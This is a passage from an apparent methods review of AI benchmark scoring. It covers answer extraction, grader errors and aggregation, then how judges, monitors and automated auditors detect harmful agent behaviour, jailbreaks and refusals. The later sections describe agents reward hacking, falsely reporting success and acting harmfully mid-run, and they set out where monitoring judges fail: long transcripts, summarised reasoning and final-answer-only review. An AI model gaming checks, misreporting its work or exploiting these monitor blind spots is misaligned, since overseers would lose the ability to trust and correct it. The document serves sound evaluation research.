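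A given method also doesn't always favour the same model. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, Qwen3.6 scored higher by option probability (80.0%) than by generated text (57.0%), the reverse of its result on RedSage-Bench. For GPT-OSS on RedSage-Bench, the pattern and the option probabilities both gave a score of about 26%, close to chance with four options, yet the model scored 84.7% in the standardised pipeline. Agreement between two extraction methods therefore doesn't show that either is right.

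Option probability measures which answer a model favours before it has written anything, while text extraction measures which answer a particular rule can find in what the model wrote. Either can be the right choice for a stated purpose, but neither compares models neutrally, even when an evaluation applies the same method to every model.

### Invalid responses and the denominator

Benchmarks differ in how they score a question when the extractor finds no answer. Let c be the number of correct answers, v the number of valid responses and n the number of questions. Some benchmarks report c/v, which leaves out the invalid responses, and others report c/n, which counts them as wrong.

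In CTI-Bench's task of giving CWE numbers for 1,000 software vulnerabilities, the extractor found an answer in only two of Gemma-4's responses, and both were right. Its score is 2/2, or 100%, by the first formula and 2/1,000, or 0.2%, by the second. Berriche and colleagues found that most of the other responses contained text but no CWE number, and some just repeated a meaningless number. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on the task with the standardised pipeline, so the missing answers had made the first score much too high and the second much too low.

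The table compares the two formulas with the standardised score for this case and three others from the audit.

| Model and task | Valid responses only (c/v) | All questions (c/n) | Standardised pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench weaknesses | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE weaknesses | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| Foundation-Sec, SECURE true-or-false | 77.8% | 1.5% | 81.1% |
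| Primus-Merged, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

Excluding invalid responses gives a figure closer to the standardised score in all four cases, but the figure is still unreliable. It is too high in two cases and too low in the other two, and Foundation-Sec's 77.8% is based on about nine responses. Excluding invalid responses also favours a model that produces readable answers only when the question is easy, much as scoring only the finished responses does. Counting invalid responses as wrong has a more predictable effect, because it can lower the score but never raise it. Berriche and colleagues use that rule and recommend also reporting the rate of invalid responses.

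They leave a question out only when the extractor itself fails, for example because its server returns an error. This never happened in their audit. If it does happen, rerunning the extractor is better than leaving the question out, as with any failed request.

### Making the extractor quote its source

Counting invalid responses doesn't recover the answers in them. A lenient extractor can recover many, but it may also produce answers that the responses don't contain. The evaluator therefore needs a way to check that every extracted answer came from the response.

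MedVision, a benchmark that asks models to detect and measure things in medical images, has such a check. Its published scores come from a pattern that accepts an answer only between a pair of answer tags. According to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, this pattern rejected 23.0% of 43,938 responses on tumour and lesion measurements and 26.2% of 37,080 responses on angles and distances. For Llama-3.2-11B, it rejected about 85% of the tumour responses.

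A second model, Gemma 4 31B, then reads every response and must quote the sentence that contains the answer. It never sees the image or the correct answer, and it isn't asked to judge whether the response is right. Ordinary software searches the original response for the quotation and, if it finds it, reads the digits from the quotation rather than from Gemma's summary. A number that the tested model never wrote therefore can't enter the results.

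The extractor can add answers that the pattern missed but can't change those it found. Each response ends up in one of four groups: an answer in the expected format, an answer in another format, no stated answer, or undetermined, which means both the pattern and the extractor failed. About 0.4% of responses are undetermined.

With this method, the share of tumour and lesion responses with a readable answer rose from 77.0% to 89.7%, and for Llama-3.2-11B it rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. The strict pattern had therefore discarded most of Llama-3.2-11B's readable answers. MedVision calls this share "success", but it counts every readable answer, accurate or not, so it doesn't show how well the model measures tumours.

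Other pipelines give the extractor more freedom. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs a series of patterns, then asks GPT-4o-mini for the letter and uses the model's letter over the pattern's whenever the model returns one. This can correct a pattern's mistakes, which MedVision's rule would leave in place, but the extractor returns only a letter, so there is no quotation to check. Berriche and colleagues used a judge that extracts and grades in a single call, so it also sees the correct answer. It is instructed not to infer or improve an answer, and people agreed with all 80 decisions in a random sample. But its errors on harder cases included crediting an answer that the tested model had mentioned without committing to it.

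MedVision's safeguard is harder to copy for written questions. An extractor can't measure a tumour in an image it hasn't seen, but it may well be able to answer a written question itself, such as which planet has the shortest year. Hiding the question helps only partly, because Molfese and colleagues cite evidence that models can often choose the right option from the options alone. Requiring the extractor to quote the response is still useful, because a response that names no option contains no answer to quote.

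An extractor can quote a response accurately and still return the wrong answer. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, checked a model-based extractor on 100 responses and put its accuracy at 98–99%, though a person reviewed only five flagged cases and ten others. In the one clear error, the evaluated model had revised part of its answer midway through the response, and the extractor returned the earlier version. A quotation check would have missed this error because the earlier version was also in the response. The evaluator can catch such errors by reading a sample of the quotations in context, focusing on responses where the model revised its answer.

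The evaluator should also save the extractor's output. MedVision warns that its extractor can give different results on identical hardware even with random sampling off, so it treats the saved output as the official record.

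## Grading answers and averaging scores

Once the pipeline has an answer, the grader checks whether it is right. For a multiple-choice question, the grader only has to compare two letters. For a number, a piece of software or a booking on a website, someone has to define in advance what counts as right, and if that definition is too narrow, the grader can reject a correct result. The pipeline then averages the marks, and some averaging methods turn a few lost marks into a large drop in the score or hide real progress.

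### How a correct answer gets a zero

Numerical answers need a tolerance, because rounding and random variation can change the last digits of a correct result. CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, takes its tolerances from data. According to Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), its developers ran each task three times by hand and used a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a new result 95% of the time. The usual formula is

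x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where x̄ is the mean of n runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a constant, 4.30 for three runs. If the runs give 0.812, 0.815 and 0.818, then s is 0.003 and the interval extends from 0.800 to 0.830. But if a paper's code gives exactly the same result every time, s is zero and the interval has no width. An agent whose computer rounds the last decimal place differently then fails. The rule was therefore strictest on the most reproducible results.

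A grader can also accept only one solution when others are valid. Some CORE-Bench questions allowed more than one reasonable reading, but the answer key contained only one. In other cases, the agent used a correct technique that the developers hadn't anticipated.

Some tasks are impossible to complete. For example, one CORE-Bench paper needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The evaluator should drop such tasks but give credit for correct answers that the grader rejected.

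### Two losses in series on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a paper in computer science, social science or medicine. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Kapoor's team, which runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini told the team that the same model did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it scored 78%.

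Carlini had also found grading errors. The team checked the affected answers by hand, gave credit for the correct ones and removed the impossible task, which raised the score to 95%.

If the model's true score is 95%, the original pipeline detected only 42/95 (44%) of its successes. This is the product of two recovery rates, 42/78 (54%) for the scaffold and 78/95 (82%) for the grader. The split is approximate because the grader's rate comes from the Claude Code run. The grader may have rejected a different share of correct answers in the CORE-Agent run, for which Kapoor gives no hand-graded score. An evaluator who fixed only the scaffold would have reported 78%, which is believable but 17 points too low.

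Changing the scaffold did not help every model. The table combines Kapoor's figures with those on the official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, all before any manual correction.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run on a small test, so chance may explain some of Opus 4.1's 9-point drop, but not Opus 4.5's 36-point gain. Kapoor doesn't know the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

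The leaderboard lists both a hand-corrected and an automatic score for Opus 4.5, but only automatic scores for the other entries. The fairer comparison between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 therefore uses their automatic scores, 78% and 62%, because the same faulty grading rules probably lowered Sonnet's score too.

### Why strong agents reveal grading errors

When Kapoor's team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and the grading errors were hardly noticeable. Many became apparent only when an agent could solve most of the tasks. Kapoor writes that automatic grading was good enough for up to 80% of the benchmark, but the rest had to be checked by hand.

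A grader that rejects correct answers lowers a strong agent's score more than a weak agent's. Suppose it rejects 18% of correct answers. An agent that can solve 20% of the tasks loses 3.6 points, and only about 4% of its recorded failures are grading errors. An agent that can solve 95% loses 17 points and scores 78%, and about 77% of its recorded failures are grading errors. Someone who read 20 recorded failures from each agent would expect to find about one grading error for the weak agent and about 15 for the strong one.

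The calculation assumes that the grader rejects correct solutions at the same rate for both agents, but the rate may be higher for the strong agent, which is more likely to find a solution that the developers didn't foresee. Either way, a grader that passed inspection with last year's models needs another inspection when a much better model arrives. The most useful tasks to check are those that the best model still fails.

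### An audit of 150 failed runs

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Their graders are usually scripts that check an answer, a web address or the final state of the machine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately labelled every run. They used the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots to decide whether the agent had really failed, the grader had rejected a success, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they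 had agreed. If the people agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided it. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had chosen.

| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
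| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Of the failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Grader errors accounted for 10.7% of all failure verdicts and broken tasks for 4.7%. Another 3.3% were unclear, and the remaining 122 runs were genuine failures. In one of these, the agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen didn't change.

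The faults differed between benchmarks. WebArena's grader rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant encountered a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task required an agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The team found no errors in WorkArena's 24 runs, but with so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. By the same method, WebArena's could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. The overall 15.3% depends on how many runs the team took from each benchmark, so it isn't an error rate for computer-use benchmarks in general.

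The 95% interval does not include uncertainty from the labellers' judgement. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% by Claude to 20.2% by one of the human groups. These were mostly the difficult cases, so the labellers would probably disagree less on a random sample.

The labels also depended on the screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An evaluator who stores only the text of a run may therefore be unable to tell that the grader was wrong.

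Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit provides no evidence about false successes. These do occur; Kapoor mentions that tau-bench, the customer-service test, counted empty responses as successes. The audit shows that some agents deserved more credit than they got, but not that the benchmarks' scores are too low overall.

### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 when it had tools and web access. The team first thought it had failed several more, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers to those problems all agreed with the corrected solutions.

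Experts who check their work against a model's answer might be too ready to agree with it. That is unlikely to explain the result here, because the team designed the problems to have answers that are hard to guess, so a corrected calculation would rarely match Astra's answer by chance.

Each problem is worth two percentage points, so the faulty keys would have noticeably lowered Astra's score. They would have been much harder to notice with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 50 problems, because a few wrong verdicts would have sat among many real failures.

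Evaluators can look for faulty answer keys by listing the questions on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key. This agreement is a reason to check the key, but it doesn't prove the key wrong, because models that make the same mistake can reach the same wrong answer. On one of the problems, which was about four dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used a published paper's formulas for five dimensions.

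Chandra and colleagues also had to allow for physicists writing the same formula in many equivalent ways and with different symbols. The team gave values for the physical quantities in each problem, including irrelevant ones, and asked for a number. They avoided using a language model to judge whether two formulas were equal, since it might have made mistakes.

This made the answers easy to compare, but after the final runs, an automated review found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use. The grading key now accepts the conventions that the tested agents chose. A future agent that chose another valid convention could still lose the mark.

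### Errors in the scoring code

HCAST is a set of software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a METR post, report that a scoring bug on HCAST led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They don't specify whether the 16% refers to the share of tasks solved or to another measure.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a more general account, describing a revision of METR's test suite. METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily exploit the task, or the scoring function had errors. METR doesn't say how many tasks had scoring errors or discuss the Sonnet bug.

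According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. This procedure is mainly meant to find false successes, while the hand-checking on CORE-Bench was meant to find correct answers that the grader had rejected. A fair review needs a sample of both successes and failures, because checking only one kind can move the score in only one direction (up for failures, down for successes).

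Corrections also make it harder to compare scores over time, as Kapoor points out. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the revised suite. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while that for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so these shifts don't measure the old scoring errors. If the old outputs still exist and the tasks haven't changed, re-scoring those outputs with the corrected grader avoids this problem.

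### All-or-nothing scores

Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole task is right. If a task has L steps and an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^L. The table shows how this probability changes as the agent improves.

| Success on each step | Tasks of 5 steps | Tasks of 10 steps | Tasks of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
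| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and passing each one requires getting 20 steps right. An agent whose success rate per step improves from 50% to 70% will almost certainly score zero both times. An improvement from 90% to 99% raises the score from about 12% to 82%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so their steps are not independent, but long tasks can still hide a lot of improvement.

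A physics benchmark, *PHYRD* (2026), shows a milder case. When a GPT model could use tools, the number of parts it got wrong fell from 21 to 12, but it completed only two more whole problems. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar effect on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. When agents wrote tests for their own code, they tended to get better intermediate results but not better final ones, because hardly any agent solved a whole problem.

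Scoring the parts separately would show this progress, but it can also mislead. A GLM model in *PHYRD* gave final answers to more parts when it had tools, and its errors rose from 61 to 70. The increase may only mean that the model attempted more parts, so the evaluator needs to report how many parts it attempted and how many it got right.

Averaging linked problems as if they were independent can also distort a score, because it can count one mistake several times. GLM 5.3 solved 21 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval* with web access and 26 without it. Chandra and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a set of linked problems, in which the agent with web access made an early sign error and carried it through.

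Some metrics require success on several runs of the same task. Kirgis and colleagues use pass^k, which estimates the probability that an agent will succeed k times in a row. If an agent has succeeded in c of n runs on a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The evaluator then averages this over all tasks. For k = 5, nine successes in ten runs give 126/252, or 50%, and eight give 22%.

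Pass^k can distinguish between agents that have the same average score. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others averages 50%, as does an agent that solves each task half the time, but the first has a pass^5 of 50% and the second has a pass^5 of 3%. METR reports a mixture of these two patterns for GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

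Requiring repeated success makes sense for a customer-service agent, which has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. But it also magnifies random grading errors. If a grader rejects one in twenty correct runs at random, a perfect agent averages 95% but has a pass^5 of only 77%. If the grader instead always rejects correct runs on the same 5% of tasks, both figures are 95%. An evaluator can detect random errors by grading the same stored run several times.

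### From probabilities to accuracy

Multiple-choice accuracy is also an all-or-nothing score, since a question counts as right only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose three models of increasing size answer the question "Which planet has the shortest year?", and the evaluator reads off the probability each model gives every option. Mercury is correct, and Venus is the wrong option with the highest probability.

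| Model | Probability of Mercury | Its logarithm | Probability of Venus | Mercury's share of all four options | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | −3.9 | 0.05 | 20% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.10 | −2.3 | 0.20 | 25% | 0 |
| Large | 0.30 | −1.2 | 0.25 | 50% | 1 |

The logarithm of Mercury's probability rises fairly steadily. Mercury's share of the total probability of the four options hardly changes at first, because the medium model has learned that the answer should be a planet and so gives more probability to Venus too. The mark leaves out even more, since it records only whether Mercury came first. Each conversion makes the steady improvement harder to see and the large model's mark harder to predict from those of the smaller models.

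An average over thousands of questions is smoother than this, because models start getting different questions right at different sizes. Log-probability can't replace accuracy. The medium model gives Mercury five times the probability that the small one does, but it would still answer Venus. An evaluator should look at log-probabilities to detect early progress and at accuracy to find out how often the model is right.

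### Choosing a success threshold

Like AISI, METR reports time horizons, but for a success rate of 50% as well as 80%. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a LessWrong post that quotes METR's announcement, gives 80% horizons of 27 minutes for Opus and 32 minutes for the GPT model. Opus is therefore well ahead at 50% but slightly behind at 80%, though the margins of error on the 50% horizons overlap.

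METR gets both numbers from one curve fitted to an agent's successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives a horizon of h / 4^(1/β). The two figures for Opus imply a β of about 0.58. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 72 minutes instead of 27.

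A few failures on very easy tasks can make the fitted curve much flatter. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that METR's curve tends to lower 80% horizons and raise 50% horizons for this reason. For recent models, other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. The choice of curve may therefore explain some of the gap between the two horizons for Opus.

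A grading error on an easy task would flatten the curve just as a real failure would. METR says it does not publish 99% horizons because they would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. It publishes its raw data and analysis code, so others can fit a different curve without rerunning the models. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its published estimates.

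## Measuring harmful or hidden behaviour

When a pipeline loses evidence in an ordinary capability test, the model looks weaker than it is, but in a test for dangerous skills or harmful acts, the same loss makes the model look safe. Nobody then has a reason to look for the fault, because the result is reassuring. The behaviour may also be rare, so the whole result can depend on a few cases.

Many sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 200, and the evaluator collects one reply to each of 500 prompts. If the pipeline detects every harmful reply, the chance of finding none is about 8%. If it detects only half of them, the chance is 29%.

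A fault that stops a model from working can also reduce the harm it does. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and sorted each outcome into safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. On 200 cases, removing the screenshots cut the average share of unsafe outcomes from 13.0% to 4.1%, but raised the share of failures from 35.3% to 77.0%. When the agents did act, they were unsafe about as often without screenshots (roughly 18% of the time) as with them (roughly 20%). An evaluator who looked only at the unsafe share would mistake the agents' failure to act for safer behaviour.

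### Refusals counted as inability

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. Many models refuse some of these tasks, and a grader that checks only for success records each refusal as a failure. These recorded failures are a poor guide to ability because the refusals may disappear if someone rewords the request or retrains the model. Kirgis and colleagues also describe "soft" refusals, which are easy to mistake for incompetence because the model stops working without explaining why.

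Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 40. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. Its true ability is between 30% and 90%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have solved. As with invalid responses, leaving refusals out makes the score too high if the refused tasks are the hardest.

Some benchmark scores count refusals as failures, and others exclude them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused runs as failures in its score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and reports the refusal rate separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) excludes refusals from the pass rate and separates refusals by the model from blocks by the provider, whose filter may stop a request that the model would have answered.

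The method of detecting refusals can cause further losses. *Beyond Success Rate* looks for phrases of apology or inability, or a notice from the provider's filter, and ends the run at the first refusal it detects. Some of those runs might have succeeded if the agent had continued. On the paper's other benchmark, an agent can refuse and still earn points with a later answer.

Two models can fail the same test for different reasons. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a refusal rate of 62%, while Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron Super 120B rarely refused and failed mostly because they were poor at working as agents. GPT-5.2's failures are much weaker evidence of harmlessness than the other two models' failures. A developer can repeat the test on a version of the model without refusal training, but an outside evaluator usually can't and should report the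 number of refusals beside the score.

### Keywords and short replies

Researchers who test jailbreaks, attempts to make a model do something it was trained to refuse, report an attack success rate. Many have calculated it by counting a reply as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't".

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with a language model that grades each reply's content. For requests in languages with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% under the keyword rule and 2.7% under the model's grading. Much of the gap is probably because confused replies and replies in other languages contain no English apology, so the keyword rule counts them as successes.

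In a safety test, mistaking a harmful reply for a refusal is worse than the opposite error. A keyword rule can make this mistake when a reply begins with an apology and then gives the harmful information. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested the classifiers then in use on such replies for *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, and found that many of the classifiers were unreliable.

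Mazeika and colleagues also found that, under keyword matching, changing the token limit on a model's replies could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. A longer reply can add a listed phrase but can't remove one, so raising the limit can lower the attack success rate but can't raise it. With a grader that looks for harmful content, a low limit can lower the rate instead, because the reply may be cut off before the harmful part. *HarmBench* therefore fixed the limit at 512 tokens and used a metric that depends less on length.

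Today's reasoning models can use more than 512 tokens even on school maths problems, so a 512-token limit is risky. If the limit cuts a model off while it is still reasoning, a content grader may find nothing harmful, while a keyword rule that searches for refusals may find none and count the attack as successful.

More recent tests often use a model to grade the content. Nguyen and colleagues' grader follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a judge model reads the entire run to look for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every attack the same response budget, because changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

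### What the judge reads

An agent can cause harm mid-run and still finish with a normal answer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much of a run a judge needs to read. The agents looked up results and ordered drugs and tests in a simulated health-record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 altered copies, each with one fault, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six open-weight models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

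The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of faulty copies that a judge flags minus the share of matching originals that it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table gives averages for the six judges when they were told to check each step.

| What the judge reads | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
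|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The records returned as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that reads only the final answer can't detect a fault that leaves that answer unchanged. The judges did no better when the fault did change it, because they had no records to check the answer against.

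In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. None of these faults changed the reply, and the judge flagged the correct original runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. Reporting only the share of faulty runs flagged would hide this failure.

Conventional graders also miss some kinds of failure. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it examines the order and the answer but not whether the agent looked at the result first. A majority of the six judges caught 95% of these runs, but only 35% of those in which the agent misreported a value. The grader caught all of the runs with misreported values. In nine of 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had identified that the value contradicted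 the record.

Combining the judges' majority vote with a rule-based checker raised detection to 97%. However, Ghafouri had selected only originals that this checker passed, so the study can't measure how often the checker raises false alarms. The tasks were also short (at most eight rounds), and the faults were artificial.

Real failures may be harder to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied customer-service agents that reported success without completing the task. Across five judges and several prompts, the best AUROC was below 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

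### Access to the reasoning

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should read the agent's reasoning. In Ghafouri's experiment, reading it didn't improve overall discrimination, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning usually made harmful tasks moderately harder to detect, though in rare cases removing it helped.

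The difference may depend on what makes an action harmful. A judge can find a wrong dose by comparing it with the record. But copying an image may be part of a routine backup or a theft, and the agent's reasoning can help show which. Ghafouri's altered runs are also a weak test of this, because most of their reasoning probably came from the original agent, which hadn't made the mistake.

Outside evaluators often can't read a model's full reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces return only a short summary of it. A judge that finds nothing worrying in a summary can't tell whether the full reasoning was harmless or the summary left something out. The evaluator should therefore state whether the judge read the full reasoning or a summary.

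### Long transcripts and summaries

Judges often do worse on longer runs. In *StepShield* (2026), a model judge's score for catching misbehaviour early fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. The judge scored 0.52 when it saw only the current step, 0.59 when it also saw the previous five, and 0.55 when it saw all the earlier steps. The drop from 0.59 to 0.55 could be due to chance.

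Judges also differ greatly in how well they handle long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two of them lost up to 39 points and ended up barely better than chance, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average over all seven declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern. The two that failed were nearly perfect on short transcripts, so an evaluator has to test a judge at the lengths it will be used on.

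Very short transcripts can also be a problem. *ObjexMT* (2025) asked six models to identify what a user was trying to achieve, and all six did worst on conversations under 1,500 characters. Extra text helps when it contains evidence. However, these conversations were far shorter than a typical agent's run.

An evaluator can give the judge a summary of a long run. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on conversations of increasing length. The first keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as the conversation proceeds, and its safety rate, the benchmark's main score, fell from 78% to 55%. The paper's own method compresses the whole transcript at once and gives the judge both the compressed version and the original, and its score fell only from 79% to 76%. A running memory can permanently lose early details, as an agent's own summaries can.

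Hong and colleagues were testing their own system against a rival, and the two systems differ in more than access to the original. The result still makes sense, because a summary can help a judge that handles long text poorly to find the evidence in it, even though it can't add any. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* likewise found that summarising in stages improved detection, especially with stronger judges. It is safest to give the judge the summary as a guide and let it consult the full transcript.

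### False alarms

A judge that reads more text also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks every step separately and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, it will flag about 63% of harmless 200-step runs at least once. Ghafouri's judges raised fewer false alarms as they read more, but those runs were short and the extra material showed that the correct actions were justified.

When a behaviour is rare, most of a judge's warnings can be false even if the judge is good. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% of runs contained a fault, 63% would be correct.

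Evaluators can often accept a high false-alarm rate. Suppose 10,000 runs include 100 harmful ones, and the judge catches 85 of them, but only a quarter of its warnings are correct. Someone then has to read 340 runs instead of 10,000. Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing searches for rare events, such as an agent deleting a database, to minimise false negatives, because people can easily check the few cases that turn up. False alarms do more damage when the evaluator reports the judge's count without checking it.

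### Automated auditors

In the tests described so far, the evaluator chose the tasks in advance. In Petri, an auditing tool, an auditor model invents a scenario, simulates the user and the surrounding software, and tries to bring out a chosen behaviour in the target model. A judge model then rates the transcript, by default from 1 to 10. A low rating may mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor failed to create conditions that would bring out the behaviour.

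*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) tested how giving the auditor extra material affects the result. It paired two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The auditor received either nothing extra, the code of a real program, or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and that benchmark's abstract. Each condition had about 20 runs, and three judges rated each run.

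The table shows the average ratings for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks.

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Real code | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 and Grok | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok and DeepSeek | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok and Grok | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

Grok 4.5 as a target thus scored from 1.32 to 9.07. The abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the auditors seem to have learned much more about which kind of scenario to build than about the target's habits. In a second experiment with different instructions, the transcripts had no clear effect, but a library of real code still lowered the ratings in three of the four pairs. Neither kind of material consistently affected the other two behaviours, which were following harmful instructions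 and supporting a bad code change under pressure.

The lower ratings with real code are hard to interpret. The code may have narrowed the range of scenarios the auditor came up with, so that the audit missed cheating it would otherwise have found. Or the target may cheat less in realistic settings, in which case the lower ratings better reflect how it behaves in use. The judges rated the scenarios as more realistic in both pairs where reward hacking fell sharply, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

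Refusals and formatting errors affected this study too. The provider blocked GPT-5.6's requests in two of the three conditions for harmful instructions, so Slater and colleagues excluded that auditor from the analysis of that behaviour. In another run, the auditor wrote its tool calls as plain text, so no audit took place. That run still received the lowest rating, as if the target had behaved perfectly. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot before relying on any of them.

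### One severe act among many harmless runs

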